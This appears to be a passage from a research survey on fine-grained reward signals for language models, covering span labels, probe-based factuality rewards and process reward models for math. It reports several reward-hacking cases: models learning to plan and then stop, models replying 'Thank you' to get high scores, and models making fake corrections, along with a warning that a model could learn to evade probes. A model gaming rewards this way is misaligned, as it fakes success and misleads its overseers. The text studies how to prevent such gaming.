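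That reading is plausible for matters of taste, but the study didn't test it by showing annotators each other's marks. Preference can't explain all the variation when the span is a dose, since an annotator who leaves 75 ml unmarked has missed a dangerous mistake. Span labels also seem much safer as evidence of a flaw than as evidence that the rest of a response is sound. At least one reader disliked a marked span, but an unmarked span may be good, or the annotator may have overlooked it or had nothing to say about it. A reward model that learned to give every unmarked sentence a positive score would reward errors that the annotator missed.

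Users' own reactions are a cheaper source of labels. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a language model to infer from each user's next message whether the previous reply had satisfied them, across 125,528 sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant. About 20% of the reactions were negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral. Each labeled span is the assistant's whole response to one request, so it can still mix good and bad work.

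The team's results suggest that many of the rejected spans were mixed. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the replies averaged 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Ignoring the rejected replies lowered the average to 37.2%, and giving them half weight lowered it to 35.1%, but a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. Another method, which explicitly pushed the model away from rejected replies and toward approved ones, beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five benchmarks in the main comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

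### Rewarding corrections to doubtful claims

A language model's internal state can also help locate errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 12B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One probe finds the factual claims in a response, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. If a claim is likely enough to be false, the model considers it in a separate context, where it can keep, retract or correct it.

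Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and for staying on topic. As with OpenAI's product of safety and helpfulness, a zero on any factor makes the reward zero. The good sentences around the claim don't enter the calculation, so sound advice about fluids couldn't compensate for failing to correct the dose.

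The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer of them initially. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of the response more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. The result also depended on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without reinforcement learning, the original model with the same probes and inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 31%.

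The trained model improved while making about as many factual claims as before. Without inserted corrections, its responses averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

Detection remains the main weakness. The probes detected 56% of the false claims in the trained model's responses. Of those, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, so only about a third of all the false claims were corrected or retracted. A wrong dose that the probes miss would stay in the answer without a penalty. The probes also don't estimate how dangerous a false claim is.

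Training against a probe could also teach a model to hide the signs that the probe detects. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They found that the trained model learned to make better corrections instead of evading the probe, but they warn that longer training could change this.

### Harm from sentences read together

Some responses mislead even though every sentence in them is true. For example, an answer about fever might give the right volume of infant paracetamol in one sentence and mention in the next that shops also sell a stronger liquid. A parent who reads both could give that volume of the stronger liquid.

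In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether automatic checks catch such cases. They split correct summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a language model retell the events in a different order. In one example, a man's violence comes before a breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

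The researchers measured how often each method scored the correct summary above a misleading one. Guessing would score 50%. FactScore, which verifies claims separately, reached 50.5% using GPT-4o mini. The same language model reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once. Two methods that check sentences instead of smaller claims reached 55.9% and 56.6%. Verifying the order of events as well as the individual facts improved on the claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 points.

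The opposite error occurs when a later clause makes a false statement harmless. Li and colleagues give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect." Scoring only the first clause would penalize a true sentence. They found that step-by-step scoring was less accurate than whole-response scoring on general tasks, especially those with long contexts.

Sentence rewards can take context into account. Wu and colleagues' factual accuracy model scores each sentence with the whole answer as input, and Qiu and colleagues' running score can fall when a new sentence completes a harmful combination. But that penalty falls on the last sentence of the combination, which may be true and useful on its own. If training removes the mention of a stronger liquid, the answer becomes safer, but the parent loses a warning that would have been valuable if it had included a dose.

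### Omissions and padding

Information missing from an answer can't be marked as a span. If the fever answer doesn't say when to call a doctor, every sentence in it can still earn a full reward. Wu and colleagues therefore scored completeness for the whole answer. When they removed the completeness reward, the answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

*IatroBench* (2026) measures medical harm from language models' statements separately from harm caused by their omissions. The two measures rank models differently, and most models' statements cause little harm. One possible explanation is that training penalizes harmful statements but often doesn't penalize missing help. The study didn't test this because its authors couldn't observe how developers had rewarded the models. They also predicted that more intensive safety training would go with a larger gap between the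 information models can provide and what they do provide, but the correlation was only 0.10.

Rewarding completeness, by contrast, encourages long answers with irrelevant material. When Wu and colleagues kept the rewards for completeness and factual accuracy but removed the one for relevance, answers became about 75% longer, largely because the model copied material from the supplied passages. The completeness score nearly tripled, while the share of clauses without relevance errors fell from 52% to 25%.

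The relevance reward doesn't remove every incentive to pad answers. With the standard weights, a true but irrelevant sentence without commas earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for relevance, so adding it raises the total by 0.2. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 halved that gain and shortened the average answer by about a quarter. But the share of sentences without factual errors also fell, from 81.6% to 76.0%, possibly because the model relied less on the passages.

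## Combining the scores of reasoning steps

Researchers have tested rules for combining step scores most directly on solutions to math problems. If nineteen of twenty steps are sound and one contains a serious error, the final answer is usually wrong, and a program can check that answer. Researchers therefore mostly agree on which solution should score higher, but disagree about which rule achieves this.

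### From step scores to a solution score

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early version. People labeled about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error in each solution. The reward model learned to predict these labels from the problem and the solution so far. The researchers then multiplied the step probabilities to estimate the chance that every step was correct.

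Other common rules use the minimum, the average or the last step's score. If nineteen steps each have a 98% chance of being correct and one has a 5% chance, the average is 0.93, the product 0.03 and the minimum 0.05. The last step's score could be 0.98 if the model has learned to score that step alone, or close to zero if it has learned to score the whole solution up to that point.

Lightman and colleagues compared the product of the step scores with the minimum by using each to pick the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, across 500 problems. The solution picked was correct for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When neutral steps counted as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. These differences are only two or three problems. A single bad step greatly lowers the score under both rules, so the comparison doesn't test averaging.

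*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with an automatic test. A language model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as good if at least one completion reaches the right answer. Each whole solution received its lowest step score. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 hard problems, this method chose a correct solution for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

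Such labels change what a step score means, and therefore which rule suits it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a score learned from completions predicts future success, not whether the step is correct. The first step of a hard problem might score 0.3 because most completions fail, even though nothing is wrong with it. Taking the minimum would then give a low score to a solution that went on to succeed. The paper found that the last step's score clearly beat the product and the minimum with completion-based labels, while the reverse was true with labels from people or judges. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found the last step best with completion-based labels, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that it did poorly with human labels.

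Even in math, averaging step scores sometimes works better than taking the minimum. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), selecting solutions by their average score yielded correct ones slightly more often. The researchers still used the minimum by default, reasoning that one error invalidates a proof. The average may have done better because, under the minimum, a single correct step wrongly given a low score can cause a sound solution to be rejected.

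Averaging step scores blurs differences in quality. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), the lowest-ranked language model scored about 77% as high as the top model when step scores were averaged, but less than half as high under a stricter measure that penalizes the first error. Adding penalties for the first error and for bad formatting brought the step-based scores closer to human judgments.

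### Why sums reward thinking without solving

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step's credit is its own reward plus the rewards of later steps. An easy step that earns 0.9 therefore adds 0.9 to the total, whether or not it helps solve the problem. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues argue in *Stop Summation* (2025) that adding up rewards this way is the main reason language models learn to exploit process reward models.

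They instead define a step's credit as the lowest score among that step and all later ones. Steps after the worst one get zero. To put this into practice, they multiply each step's score r_i by a weight,

e^(−r_i/T) / (e^(−r_1/T) + … + e^(−r_n/T)),

and then add up the results as usual. When the temperature T is small, almost all the weight goes to the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum.

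Cheng and colleagues use the example of a nine-step attempt at a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The researchers illustrate the rule with a temperature of T = 1 but trained with T = 0.1, so the last column applies their formula at T = 0.1.

| Step | Score | Credit under a sum | Minimum-based credit, T = 1 | Minimum-based credit, T = 0.1 |
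|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
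| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum encourages planning and discourages every attempt to solve the problem, so the model can raise its reward by planning and then stopping. The minimum-based credit discourages the whole attempt and prevents good steps from making up for bad ones. At the lower temperature, however, the sound early steps lose as much credit as the first mistake.

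Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25 when step rewards were summed. By step 80, the model's average on five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Training with minimum-based credit stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from rewarding only correct final answers. Combining the minimum with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3, but nearly all of its lead over those two methods came from one small competition test, AMC23. On the other four benchmarks, the minimum-based, answer-only and combined methods all averaged between 45 and 46.

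This is strong evidence against one way of summing step rewards, but it doesn't show that compensation is the cause. Summing also produces larger credits, which grow with the number of steps, and these could be the cause instead. Training on an average would help separate the two explanations, because an average stays within a fixed range but still lets good steps offset bad ones. Summed step rewards also don't always fail. In *Math-Shepherd*, Mistral-7B was trained with a reward after each step, using PPO, which normally adds up later rewards. Its accuracy on school math problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. The KL penalty in that experiment was 40 times as strong as Cheng and colleagues', which may have helped.

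Using the lowest step score as the reward also didn't prevent every exploit. When the process reward model supplied the only reward, training still broke down after about 270 steps. The language model learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and received high scores. The reward model reads from left to right, so its scores for these openings couldn't reflect the missing solution, and the minimum had no low score to pick up.

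### Later tests and alternatives

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reused Cheng and colleagues' code with two new reward models. One learned from human step labels, and the other from a language model's own estimates of where the first error was. With the human-labeled model as part of the reward, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps. With the other model alone, training finished without signs of exploitation, and accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 reached 82.9%, compared with 80.1% from rewarding correct answers. Both reward models eventually failed with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. All these runs used minimum-based credit, so they show that the choice of reward model matters, but they don't test whether a sum would have done worse.

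Taking the minimum step score works only if the reward model gives the wrong step a low score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that current models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones, since even a failed solution usually starts with correct steps. In Lightman and colleagues' dataset, 73% of the labeled steps were correct.

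Adding step rewards to an outcome reward can cause similar problems outside math. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos and rewarded both good working habits and the result. When the weight on habits was fixed, the habit reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the outcome was rewarded. Reducing the weight to zero early in training eased the problem.

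*PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among solutions, limits each solution's score based on a verifier's verdict on the final answer. If the verifier judges the answer wrong, the solution scores below 0.3, however many of its steps look sound. If it judges the answer right, the solution scores at least 0.5, and cleaner reasoning raises the score further. Good steps can therefore raise a solution's rank among others with the same verdict, but can't move it above one with a better verdict.

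Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use a compromise between the worst step and the average to train the reward model itself. They know only whether each final answer is correct. Their model estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t, and combines these estimates as

w_1·p_1 + … + w_n·p_n, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p_1/α) + … + e^(p_n/α)).

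A small α makes the result close to the highest error probability, while a large one makes it close to the average. Using the highest probability alone failed because the reward model learned to predict almost no chance of error until the final step, where it could judge the whole solution, so it no longer located mistakes.

The softer rule worked better. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, compared with 38.1 for the best rival that also learned without human step labels. That result used α = 1, a setting that fits the term "weakest link" only loosely. If the model gives the last step of a twenty-step solution an error probability of 1 and every other step 0, the formula gives the whole solution an error probability of just 0.13, closer to the average of 0.05 than to the maximum of 1. With α = 0.2, which worked best on a different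 training set, the result is 0.89. For questions from 14 subjects, including law and health, the best α was 0.03, which is almost a pure maximum. The best setting seems to vary with the data and the model.

### Locating an error without lowering the score much

Some reward models score individual tokens. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward from examples of expert reasoning instead of step labels. To test whether this reward locates mistakes, they changed one number or operator in correct solutions to school math problems and looked for the largest drop in reward between consecutive scores.

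| Reward model | Drop within 1 token of the error, scoring every token | Chance | Drop within 7 tokens, scoring every 15 tokens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% | 11.4% | 65.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% | 12.1% | 86.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% | 11.7% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The paper's headline figure is 86.1%, but chance would give 56%. The result on the stricter test is more impressive, with accuracy four to five times chance. That result may still overstate how well the reward models handle natural mistakes, because they were also trained on expert solutions with inserted errors.

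Fanconi and colleagues score a whole solution by the mean of its token rewards, so a sharp drop in reward at one token has little effect on the solution's score unless later tokens also score poorly. During training, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the language model doesn't learn directly which token was wrong. Token-level rewards could also be unstable. Qwen2.5-7B solved 38.4% of the study's school math problems after training with them, compared with 85.8% when the reward came from the final token alone.

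### Mistakes that the model later corrects

The main objection to using the minimum is that reasoning models often make mistakes and then correct them. If step 12 scores 0.05 and step 14 corrects it, the minimum remains 0.05 even if the final answer is right. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, the correction also receives no credit of its own, because it comes after the worst step.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond the First Error* that process reward models undervalue solutions that make an error and then correct it. They tested three models on solutions that all reached the right answer, some without errors and some after a correction.

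| Process reward model | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |

To fix this, they keep labeling steps after the first error. They mark a step wrong if it builds on a mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. They then score the whole solution by its last step. When choosing among 64 solutions to each problem, their model picked a correct one for 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best model. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it only tied with Math-Shepherd.

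Other methods still penalize the original mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a judge relabel a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it, even when the final answer is right. This makes the step label more accurate, but taking the minimum over such labels would still reject the recovered solution. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) penalizes a wrong thought in a correct solution in proportion to how often the model solves that problem. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, the penalty is a quarter of the maximum, which leaves room for trial and error on hard problems.

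Successful corrections may matter less than the objection assumes. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning before a model's first candidate answer from the reflection that follows. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy mainly by making the first answer better, not by teaching the model to fix wrong ones. But that reflection excludes corrections made before the first answer, which a minimum also punishes. *FoE* (2026) examined the solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote after its first one and found that true corrections were less common than refusals to correct and fake corrections, which only appear to fix the error. A reward model therefore has to check that a correction works and can't rely on phrases such as "let me reconsider".

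### Why harmful details are different

Jia and colleagues also suggest handling corrections by removing the retracted steps and scoring only the remaining reasoning. They describe this as a possible extension and did not test it. It makes sense for math, because a mistake that no longer supports the answer does no further damage.

The same applies to an honest error in hidden reasoning. If a model first calculates 75 ml, corrects it to 7.5 ml and shows the parent only the second figure, the mistake has done no harm. If the reply includes both figures, the correction still helps, but a hurried parent might act on the first. Some harmful details can't be taken back. Someone who asks how to make a weapon can use the instructions even if the next paragraph retracts them, so scoring only the last step, or only what remains after a retraction, would miss the harm.

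Errors also spread further in math because later steps usually depend on earlier ones, which is why Lightman and colleagues could stop labeling at the first mistake. In the fever answer, the advice about fluids doesn't depend on the dose. Researchers can also easily check the reward model against a math problem's final answer, and Cheng and colleagues needed such checks on only a tenth of their problems to limit exploitation. Harmful content has no equivalent answer key, and researchers can't use accuracy on math problems to decide how large the penalty for a dangerous detail should be.
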